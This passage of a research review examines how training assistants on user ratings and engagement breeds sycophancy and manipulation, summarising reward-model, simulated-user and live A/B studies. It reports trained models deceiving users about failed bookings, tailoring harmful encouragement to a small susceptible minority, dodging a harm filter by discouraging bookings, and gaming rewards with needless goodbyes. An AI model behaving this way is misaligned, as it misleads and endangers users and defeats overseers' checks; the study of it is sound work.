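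Another risk is that a model penalized for agreeing will also ignore good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how often models adopt an answer suggested by the user or by a source described as reliable. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, which makes it look far less sycophantic. But it followed the source described as reliable only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, and half of the suggestions were correct.

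They also found that a user's false belief shifted the models' answers by about the same amount whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. They conclude that deference on factual questions is partly a general tendency to update on whatever is in the conversation, and less an attempt to win approval than many researchers assume. This is consistent with the covariance result, because training on approval makes agreeing replies more common whatever their cause, and a model trained to agree could easily keep agreeing when no user will see the answer.

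### When ratings make a model more candid

If the covariance is negative, the same training removes flattery. This requires users to recognize the flattery and dislike it enough to rate the reply lower.

Suppose that, in the worked example, users rate the flattering reply 0.9 when they miss the flattery and 0.1 when they notice it, while the candid reply still gets 0.4. If a share d of users notice, the flattering reply averages 0.9 − 0.8d, which is below 0.4 only if more than 62.5% of users notice. If half of them notice, the flattering reply averages 0.5 and still scores higher than the candid one.

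In coding, where users usually notice a failure, d can be close to 1. But an assistant can also do work the user never sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an agent that installs software and can either leave error messages visible or hide them. Training favours the agent that hides them unless the rater suspects hidden errors strongly enough and minds them enough. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which a booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through.

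Users may also notice a fault when it is gross and miss it when it is mild. Suppose a starting model gives 80% candid replies, 18% mildly flattering ones and 2% grossly flattering ones. In comparisons with a candid reply, people choose the mildly flattering reply 60% of the time and the grossly flattering one 1% of the time. Training on the resulting scores with β at 1 cuts gross flattery to 0.02% but raises mild flattery to 25%, so the total share of flattering replies rises from 20% to about 25%. An engineer who had checked the average scores before training would have been reassured, because the few very low scores for gross flattery pull the average for all flattering replies slightly below the average for candid ones.

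### Choosing a version is also optimization

A company that never trains on ratings can still optimize for them by making several versions of a model and releasing the one with the best ratings. This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of replies.

Suppose the candidates differ a little in how much they flatter, and that ratings and flattery both follow a bell curve across candidates with a correlation of ρ. The winner of K candidates will then, on average, be more flattering than the typical candidate by

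ρ · e(K) standard deviations

where e(K) is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.16 for five candidates and 1.54 for ten. With a correlation of 0.3, choosing the best of five adds about 0.35 standard deviations of flattery. If each winner becomes the basis for the next set of candidates, and the candidates vary as much each time, five releases add up to about 1.7.

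The correlation of ρ = 0.3 is an assumption. If users mark flattery down, ρ is negative and the same procedure makes each release more candid. If ρ is positive, larger A/B tests make the selection for flattery more efficient, because they remove noise from the ratings and so strengthen the correlation.

Selection by ratings is safer if a sycophancy test, which OpenAI lacked in April, has already removed the most flattering candidates.

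### What an average can hide

Some faults affect too few conversations to show up in an average rating, even when users notice and hate them. For example, an A/B test might have 100,000 rated conversations in each arm and a thumbs-up rate of 80%. If the new version raises the frequency of a serious harm from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 2 in 10,000, it adds ten harmful conversations. Even if all ten users switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, the rate would drop by only 0.01 percentage points.

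The sampling error of the difference between the arms is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0018

or 0.18 percentage points, about 18 times as large as the drop. To give the drop an even chance of passing the usual 5% significance test, the company would need more than 120 million rated conversations in each arm. If it instead counted the harmful conversations directly, about 115,000 per arm would do. The information is in the conversations, and averaging the ratings throws nearly all of it away.

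Ten users who report what happened could alert the company, which is one reason feedback can reveal problems even when it fails to prevent them. But that depends on users recognizing the harm. If they press thumbs-up instead, the average rating rises slightly when it should fall.

The harm may also be concentrated in one group. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, and the model learned to recognize those users and give them such replies while treating the rest properly. An average over all users would look fine, and so would most of the conversations that staff read.

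### When people's choices conflict with what they want

So far the calculations have treated a high rating or a return visit as a sign that the user is better off, unless the user has missed something. But people also make choices they know they will regret. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

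Their platform wants its users to be happy and isn't trying to exploit them, but it can observe only how long they stay. The model describes people who scroll through posts or videos, each with an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side decides whether to visit, and gets an average value v from each item until its interest runs out. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. Spending the same time elsewhere would be worth W per item. The impulsive side moves on to the next item with probability p, whatever the considered side wants. The expected length of a visit and its expected value to the user are then

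length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, a visit without impulses lasts 10 items and is worth 5. If the platform improves its content so that the user stays interested for 14 items, the visit is worth 7. If it instead makes the content harder to put down, with p at 0.8, the visit also lasts 14 items but is worth only 1. The platform sees the same increase in visit length in both cases.

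As p rises further, visits lengthen until they are worth nothing to the user, who then quits. The company would see its metric improve steadily until that sudden loss. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can change only p, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero value.

In this model, a return visit is better evidence than a long visit because the user's considered side decides whether to return. It is still weak evidence, since the user returns in the same way whether the visit is worth 5 or barely more than 0. The model also leaves out habit and addiction.

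*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies users who want to steer an algorithm optimized for engagement. If they always engage, the algorithm gains nothing by offering anything different, so they have to use it less until it does. This is a lot to ask of someone seeking help from a chatbot psychologist, one of the paper's examples, where the user decides with some thought whether to start a conversation but then continues it on impulse.

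### Preferences that the assistant changes

An assistant can also raise its ratings by changing what the user wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would rate the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure +100. His ratings total 0 after two exposures and +100 after three, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as they come in does best by converting him if it can expose him at least three times.

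It does even better if only Bob's final judgment counts, because his earlier objection is then ignored. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual way of training assistants on human comparisons similar, since people judge a reply after it has affected them. People can therefore prefer a reply because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or leaves something out.

Changes in users' preferences could also make a stable rate of flattery drift. Suppose users in the worked example get used to praise, and their rating of candid replies falls from 0.4 to 0.2. With the weight on ratings still at 0.2, the next round of training produces 17% flattering replies instead of 12%. This happens even though the developer has not changed the training method and the ratings accurately reflect what users now like.

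OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would partly address this problem. Carroll and colleagues show that a longer horizon can expose harms that a short one misses, as when clickbait gets a click but later loses the reader's trust. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to be rewarded for slower kinds of influence, such as Bob's conversion.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. An assistant that kept to the user's original preferences would keep encouraging a therapy patient's unhealthy habits of thought after the patient had begun to question them. If it could influence people only in ways that both their earlier and later selves would approve of, it would often have to do nothing. Sometimes the goal is to change preferences, as in therapy or education. A story about a good teacher could have the same numbers as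 the story about Bob, so the developer has to decide which changes are acceptable before the ratings are useful.

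## Training experiments with simulated users and preference data

The covariance result can predict whether flattery will grow only if we know which replies score higher. Experiments have to establish whether reward models score flattery higher and what a model learns when its training rewards approval. Most of these experiments used small open models and had another language model play the user, so they are better evidence about the incentives in training than about how deployed products behave.

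### What an early reward model favoured

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed crowdworkers' choices between pairs of replies, using data published by Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's own views. A statistical model using only those features correctly predicted the crowdworker's choice on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

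Crowdworkers tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was consistently one of the best predictors of their choice, though not always the best. They also favored truthful replies and rewarded many other features, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

The researchers next studied the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, and measured three kinds of sycophancy. A model shows feedback sycophancy if it praises a text more when the user likes it, answer sycophancy if it shifts a factual answer towards the user's belief, and mimicry sycophancy if it repeats the user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. When the reward model was used to select the best of several replies, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as the number of replies increased to 32. But feedback and mimicry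 sycophancy rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed to it. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it, but this one didn't. It did better when they added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored, so it could apparently detect more sycophancy than its ordinary scores penalized.

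They also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. The reward model preferred a persuasive sycophantic reply to a correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic replies, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions the model still preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, but they didn't hold the misconceptions, which should have made them more impartial than a real user.

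### An open reward model that reduced sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, got a different result with Starling, a publicly available reward model. They asked the language model OpenChat to comment on poems, sometimes telling it that the user really liked the poem and sometimes that the user really disliked it. They measured how much more often its comments became more positive when told the user liked the poem than when told the user disliked it. When Starling picked the best of N comments, this gap shrank as N increased to 32.

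Starling's developers had also trained OpenChat against it with reinforcement learning. The resulting model was only slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat, which was already quite sycophantic.

Papadatos and Freedman offer two possible explanations. The first is that Starling learned only from AI-generated preferences, so it couldn't have picked up a liking for agreement directly from people, although the model that generated the preferences had sycophantic tendencies. The second is that Starling may have been too small to learn to favour flattery. Selecting responses with UltraRM, a larger reward model trained partly on human preferences, widened the gap. But UltraRM differs from Starling in both size and data, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

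Best-of-N sampling also seems to be an unreliable predictor of the effects of reinforcement learning. With the Claude 2 reward model, best-of-N sampling reduced mimicry but training increased it, though the two tests used different starting models and prompts. With Starling, sampling reduced feedback sycophancy and training raised it slightly. A developer who tests a reward model only with best-of-N sampling could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe to train on.

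### Training on simulated thumbs

Crowdworkers paid to judge replies usually don't need the answers themselves. Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on feedback from its users instead, using language models to simulate the users.

The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, another copy of Llama played the users who talked to the model and rated its replies from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini replaced that copy in one of the four settings, where Llama wasn't realistic enough. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The model then trained on both groups with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad rather than from pairs. The next round began with the updated model, as it would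 at a company that kept retraining on its users' latest ratings.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A conversation with no mention of the booking tool's error, which the user can't see | To claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had failed |
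| Advice on an action | A conversation after which the user tries something harmful and enjoys it | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme, even though the model showed almost none at the start in most settings. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asks whether she could take medication from work, sell it and replace it after a big win. The trained model calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory closely so that nobody notices. Harmful behaviour increased similarly in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

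In the first therapy experiments, every user rewarded harmful encouragement. The researchers considered this unrealistic, so they divided the users into two groups. Most users rated sound advice higher, and the rest, as few as 2%, rated encouragement higher. Notes on each user, like those an assistant with memory might keep, described the second group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and continued to give the others sound advice.

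An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. If a model can't tell the groups apart, encouraging everyone gets a higher average rating than advising everyone only when over 60% of users are susceptible. But if it can, it gets the highest average by encouraging just the susceptible users, however few there are.

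The model learned the harmful behaviour even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the only clue was a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned the behaviour faster than it had when the notes described people as gullible, perhaps because that word had made it more careful. In another version, the users' opening messages were identical and the model had to tell the two groups apart during the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Removing the notes from an assistant's memory would therefore not fully protect users.

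### Safeguards that helped, and some that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding ordinary safety data, which were published examples of good and bad replies, to every round of training. The harm decreased only a little, although these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs.

Filtering the training conversations worked better. Before training, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful. They tried several versions of the filter, including one with written principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce harmful replies from borderline ones that passed.

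In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors and gave hiding an error as an example of deception. Users would soon discover a false confirmation, but they may never learn that a booking failed if the model talks them out of the trip.

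Standard tests would have given the developer little warning. The researchers ran two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a toxic language test on the trained models. The scores often hardly changed, even when every user in training had rewarded harm. When only 2% of users in therapy conversations had rewarded it, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores even where the model still encouraged harmful habits.

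This is a problem for any company that relies on a general sycophancy test before release, as OpenAI promised to do after April 2025. To detect the behaviour, the test has to include the kinds of user and request that trigger it. Williams and colleagues found that a language model could identify overt harm in conversations like those used in training but often missed subtler nudging. Outsiders usually don't have such conversations, so the developer would have to run that check.

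### What simulated users can establish

Simulated users gave all the ratings in these experiments. The booking tool always failed, and users who tried something harmful enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues concede that both features are unrealistic, but say their aim was to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to measure how common it is. Even a small minority of users who rate harmful responses highly could be enough to produce manipulation, and some real users probably do this. They may like validation, give a rating before the damage appears, miss something the assistant did or deliberately steer it towards harm.

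They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which models trained on real people's judgments of their replies learned to mislead those people about factual and coding questions. Repeatedly retraining their own models on feedback from real users would have been expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify ethically.

The reply is convincing on the point it addresses. The researchers assumed that some harmful responses earn higher ratings, so the experiment is not evidence that they do. Under that assumption, training led the model to produce those responses despite its earlier safety training and to direct them at the users who would reward them, while its standard test scores barely changed. An incentive of this kind is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, at least in models of this size.

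It is unclear from these experiments how often the same thing happens in products. The simulated ratings covered every conversation on a fine scale, but real users rate very few replies. A company with millions of conversations could recover some of the lost information, but ratings from 2% of its users would still give only a faint signal. Approval was also the entire reward in these experiments, except in the runs with safety data, whereas Meta combined predicted reactions with rewards for helpfulness and safety. More simulation wouldn't reveal the share of susceptible users or the strength of the other signals in a real product.

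### Training to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win an audience's approval with sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers trained the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the reasons the audience gave. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

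The trained models generally won more often against the originals, and GPT-4o then searched their texts for misconduct. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79% (about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024), while Qwen's win rate rose by 7.5 percentage points. Under the same method, Llama's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular.

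After Qwen was trained with the simpler method, misrepresentation in its sales pitches increased by 57%, from about 9 pitches to 15, but it won practically no more sales than before. Competitive success therefore doesn't explain the increase very well. Fine-tuning may have made the model careless in some other way, or there may be too few pitches to draw a conclusion from.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income, instead of the biographies used originally. Populist rhetoric still rose by an average of 19%, and misrepresentation by 18%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

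Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result in simulation. This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people rewarded the false ones. The simulated buyers saw only the two pitches and couldn't check them against the product description. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on other information and might penalize fabrication, which would weaken the effect.

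### Ratings given after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training goes better if the rating comes after the user learns how things turned out. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has a language model simulate what the user does next and what results from it before asking for a rating. For example, a buyer who was promised a silicone phone case would receive it and find out what it is made of before the rating is given.

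In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see every feature, but the customer has to ask about them. The researchers score the outcome separately from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks a required feature scores −1. The score for a suitable purchase is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scores 0.8.

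When the chatbot was trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the outcome score fell below zero. It learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the simulated customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before rating the chatbot, satisfaction and outcomes improved together. The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

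The simulated outcome is based on the product's actual features, regardless of what the chatbot said about them. Exaggeration may still persuade the customer to buy, but it can't change the product they receive, so training no longer rewards it.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, both trained on simulated ratings:

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
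|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these chatbots by their immediate ratings would have seen a tie. For the first chatbot, those ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase turned out. The shoppers were real people, so this part of the evidence doesn't depend on simulated users' preferences. However, they weren't spending their own money, and the chatbot's replies had been prepared in advance.

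Shopping suits the method because one fact shows whether the advice was good, and the customer soon learns it. Coding sometimes gives similar feedback. Cursor records whether an edit survives in the user's code, which works as a natural hindsight rating. It is harder to say when the poet praised for a flawed haiku, or the person told to blame their partner, would learn that the praise or advice was wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with long chains of consequences would need a more elaborate simulation.

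Hindsight also doesn't help if the assistant has changed what the user wants, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Later feedback is useful only if it concerns a particular outcome. For example, a company can't tell from a user's return the next day whether the previous day's advice worked.

### Sycophancy that begins before the ratings

Sharma and colleagues had noticed sycophancy at the start of reinforcement learning. Researchers have since traced it through all of training, using open models whose developers publish a copy from each stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on each of three such models, for nine comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons,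 by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

One of the models, Tülu 3, scored 47.5% on a test of flattering personal advice after pre-training, 74.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 73.7% after preference training. Another model, OLMo 3, had the largest increase late in training, on a test of agreement with users' opinions. Its score rose only from 79.6% to 81.8% with preference training, but it scored 93.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on answers that software can check.

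Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame for sycophancy than people's preferences. Their evidence is strong against the idea that preference training creates sycophancy from nothing, but weaker as a defence of user ratings, because these models learned from fixed datasets and not from thumbs-up in a live product. A model can also pick up flattery through supervised fine-tuning, without seeing a rating, if the replies it imitates come from an older model that learned from people's ratings.

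Studies of where sycophancy starts have disagreed partly because they measured different things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They measured a model's lead, the logarithm of how many times more probable its own answer is than the one the user suggests. The model switches to the user's answer only if the suggestion reduces that lead to zero.

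Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's suggested answer 10%, a lead of about 2.1 when measured as the natural log of their ratio. Another model gives them 50% and 25%, a lead of about 0.7. If the suggestion reduces both leads by 1.5, only the second model changes its answer, though the suggestion influenced both equally. Post-training tends to make models more certain, so it can make them look less sycophantic even if they give the user's opinion as much weight as before.

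With this measure, Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins. After pre-training, every model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The pre-trained models rarely abandoned a correct answer because the user objected, but every post-trained version did so more than the model it came from. If the user's objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up answers they were sure of nearly as often as answers they were unsure of. This second behaviour is closer to what people mean by flattery, and it appears in post-training, where developers have the most control. Post-training includes imitation as well as preference training, so the result doesn't show that ratings in particular cause the behaviour.

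Training can also reward agreement without human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from an AI judge that followed written criteria. They picked 20 admirable values that seemed likely to favour flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write criteria for each without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views. For comparison, they wrote criteria that favoured the opposite of each value.

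After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. The difference went the same way for all 20 values and was still growing when training ended. However, the effect was small, and the researchers had chosen the values to find it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

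Training models to be warm seems to carry a similar risk. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by about 11 points when the user had stated a belief. Ratings that favour warm replies could therefore increase sycophancy even if users don't reward agreement itself.

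Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured their largest effect without any training, by giving 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message, as a memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users were synthetic and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so the figures don't measure how often real users encounter the problem. But they suggest that a company could make an assistant more sycophantic by turning on memory, without changing the model or collecting ratings.

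## Tests on live users

Experiments with simulated users can't show how often real people reward flattery. Some companies have trained models on their customers' reactions and then run A/B tests of the resulting models. These tests can show that a model changed whatever the company measured while the test ran. Companies have mostly measured reactions, length of use and return visits, and seldom flattery or whether users were better off.

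### Training Meta AI to earn hearts

Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues checked whether hearts predicted more than momentary pleasure. They compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active in the second week, adjusting for differences such as the number of prompts each had sent. A 10-percentage-point increase in the rate of giving hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active. A similar increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

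These effects are modest. If half of a group would stay anyway, 8% higher odds means about 52% stay, and 10 points is a very large difference for a reaction that one message in a thousand receives. People who give hearts may also have liked the assistant more from the start, so the correlation doesn't show that getting other users to give hearts would bring them back.

The reward model trained on hearts predicted users' approval well but was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Given one message that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained directly on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts in Meta's live tests.

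The comparison of Meta's three versions came out as follows:

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test, against weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The original version earned about 1,000 hearts and the most heavily tuned one about 1,280. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for this 28% increase and 1% to 19% for the smaller increase of 9.7%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can send many. With a stricter calculation, the interval for the larger increase would very likely still exclude zero, but the interval for the smaller one might not.

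The helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. If differences in score are treated as log-odds, the gap of 0.25 between the original and the last version implies that Meta's annotators would choose the original's reply about 56% of the time. They would choose it about 52% of the time over a reply from the version with a weight of 0.1.

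The most visible change was in tone. Both tuned versions were more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one pair of replies to a user having a bad day, the original asked what was on the user's mind. The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart left out that question, added that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users have little to check a reply against.

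Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with a weight of 0.3 therefore learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a wonderful day and said goodbye, and it did so again after each new line of gibberish.

But this odd behaviour explains very little of the gain. If a reply containing "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% increases the overall heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from something else, which Han and colleagues think was mainly the warmer tone. They didn't measure sycophancy, so it is unclear how much of that warmth was flattery.

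### Tuning the weight

Han and colleagues found no visible reward hacking at a weight of 0.1. They concluded that this version struck a healthy balance, and that trying several weights is an effective way to limit over-optimization. Their results give some support to this second conclusion, since the repetitive goodbyes disappeared at the lower weight and helpfulness fell much less.

But the side effects didn't all shrink in proportion. The lower weight produced about 35% of the higher weight's increase in hearts and 28% of its loss in helpfulness, but 62% of its increase in goodbyes. It also halved follow-up questions, and it raised safety violations as much as the higher weight did. A developer who lowers the weight until the strange replies stop may still leave most of a less noticeable change in place. Mild flattery could easily remain unless the developer scored each version for it.

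If predicted hearts have any weight, a reply can still make up for being less helpful by being more likely to get a heart. Han and colleagues suggest that future work use a stricter rule and count predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. That should stop needless goodbyes, since annotators would presumably find them unhelpful. It would be less effective against flattering replies that annotators also like.

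A second team at Meta went further and stopped using predicted reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common. A reward model trained on those reactions learned to favour flattery, which the researchers compare to the fault OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Users also tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. The same habit could explain why the versions trained on hearts asked fewer questions.

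The team still used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but only to help rank candidate replies for the model to imitate. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Training could therefore no longer push the model toward users' predicted reactions without limit.

Even a corrected reward may not remove a habit. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. It might also copy flattery from earlier messages, though the team didn't test that.

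### A live test that caught over-optimization

Meta's character team also had a version that failed, version 12. A reward model trained on conversations with the public scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. Another, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day A/B test, users came back on about as many days as before, but those who used the product used it 2.9% less. The share of replies containing emojis had also jumped.

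Here the live test worked as supporters of the safety-net view describe. Training had raised the score without improving what it was meant to measure, and the test revealed this within a week. The team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions raised engagement again.

The live test could reveal this fault because people used version 12 less, but a fault that increased use would have counted as progress. Seven of the eight versions Meta released after the public launch raised engagement, by as much as 19.4% on the measure of how much people used the characters. Over all 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy replies became less common. Nie and colleagues count both changes as improvements. Many users would agree about the preaching, but neither figure distinguishes warmth from flattery.

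### Chatbots trained to bring people back

Chai, an app on which people talk to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures, published tests of this kind before Meta did. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained small reward models to predict what a user would do after each reply. The chatbot drafted four replies, and the user saw the one with the highest score. Chai gave three such reward models to separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had none:

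| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies only for continuation lengthened conversations the most and raised retention the least. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that a longer visit is weaker evidence of value than a return visit. In other tests, with more data and more careful tuning, Chai lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

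Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the top mark of four stars 84% of the time, so the ratings did little to distinguish good replies from average ones. Selecting replies likely to get four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Avoiding the worst replies, by selecting those likely to get at least two or three stars, lengthened conversations by 9 to 10%. Ratings may therefore be better for identifying bad replies than for ranking good ones.

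Irvine and colleagues treated engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot and measured nothing else about its users, so a user who came back out of loneliness counted the same as one who came back for any other reason.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Slingshot AI trained its mental-health chatbot, Ash. The researchers built a model that predicts 39 things a user might do next, such as agreeing with the chatbot, reporting an insight, or returning within a certain number of days. They then simulated 1,500 conversations with these predictions weighted in different ways.

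When Zhu and colleagues chose replies only to win the user's agreement, which they call sycophancy, predicted retention improved 95% as much as it did with the company's preferred mixture of 26 signals. When they chose replies for relational signals such as agreement, the simulated users wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress. The researchers interpret this as users disclosing less rather than feeling better. A company watching only retention and signs of distress would have seen both improve.

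Slingshot used the simulation to reject such weightings before they reached customers. It trained Ash on the mixture, and in a live A/B test both retention and signs of therapeutic progress, such as users gaining insights, rose. This is encouraging evidence that a company can raise retention without pursuing agreement alone. But the company must decide beforehand which ways of raising retention are unacceptable, because the agreeable version would probably have raised retention in a live test too. The finding about agreement rests on simulated conversations and predicted returns. In earlier experiments, when the predictions and the live results both showed a significant change, they agreed on its direction 86% of the time.

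### When users can check the result

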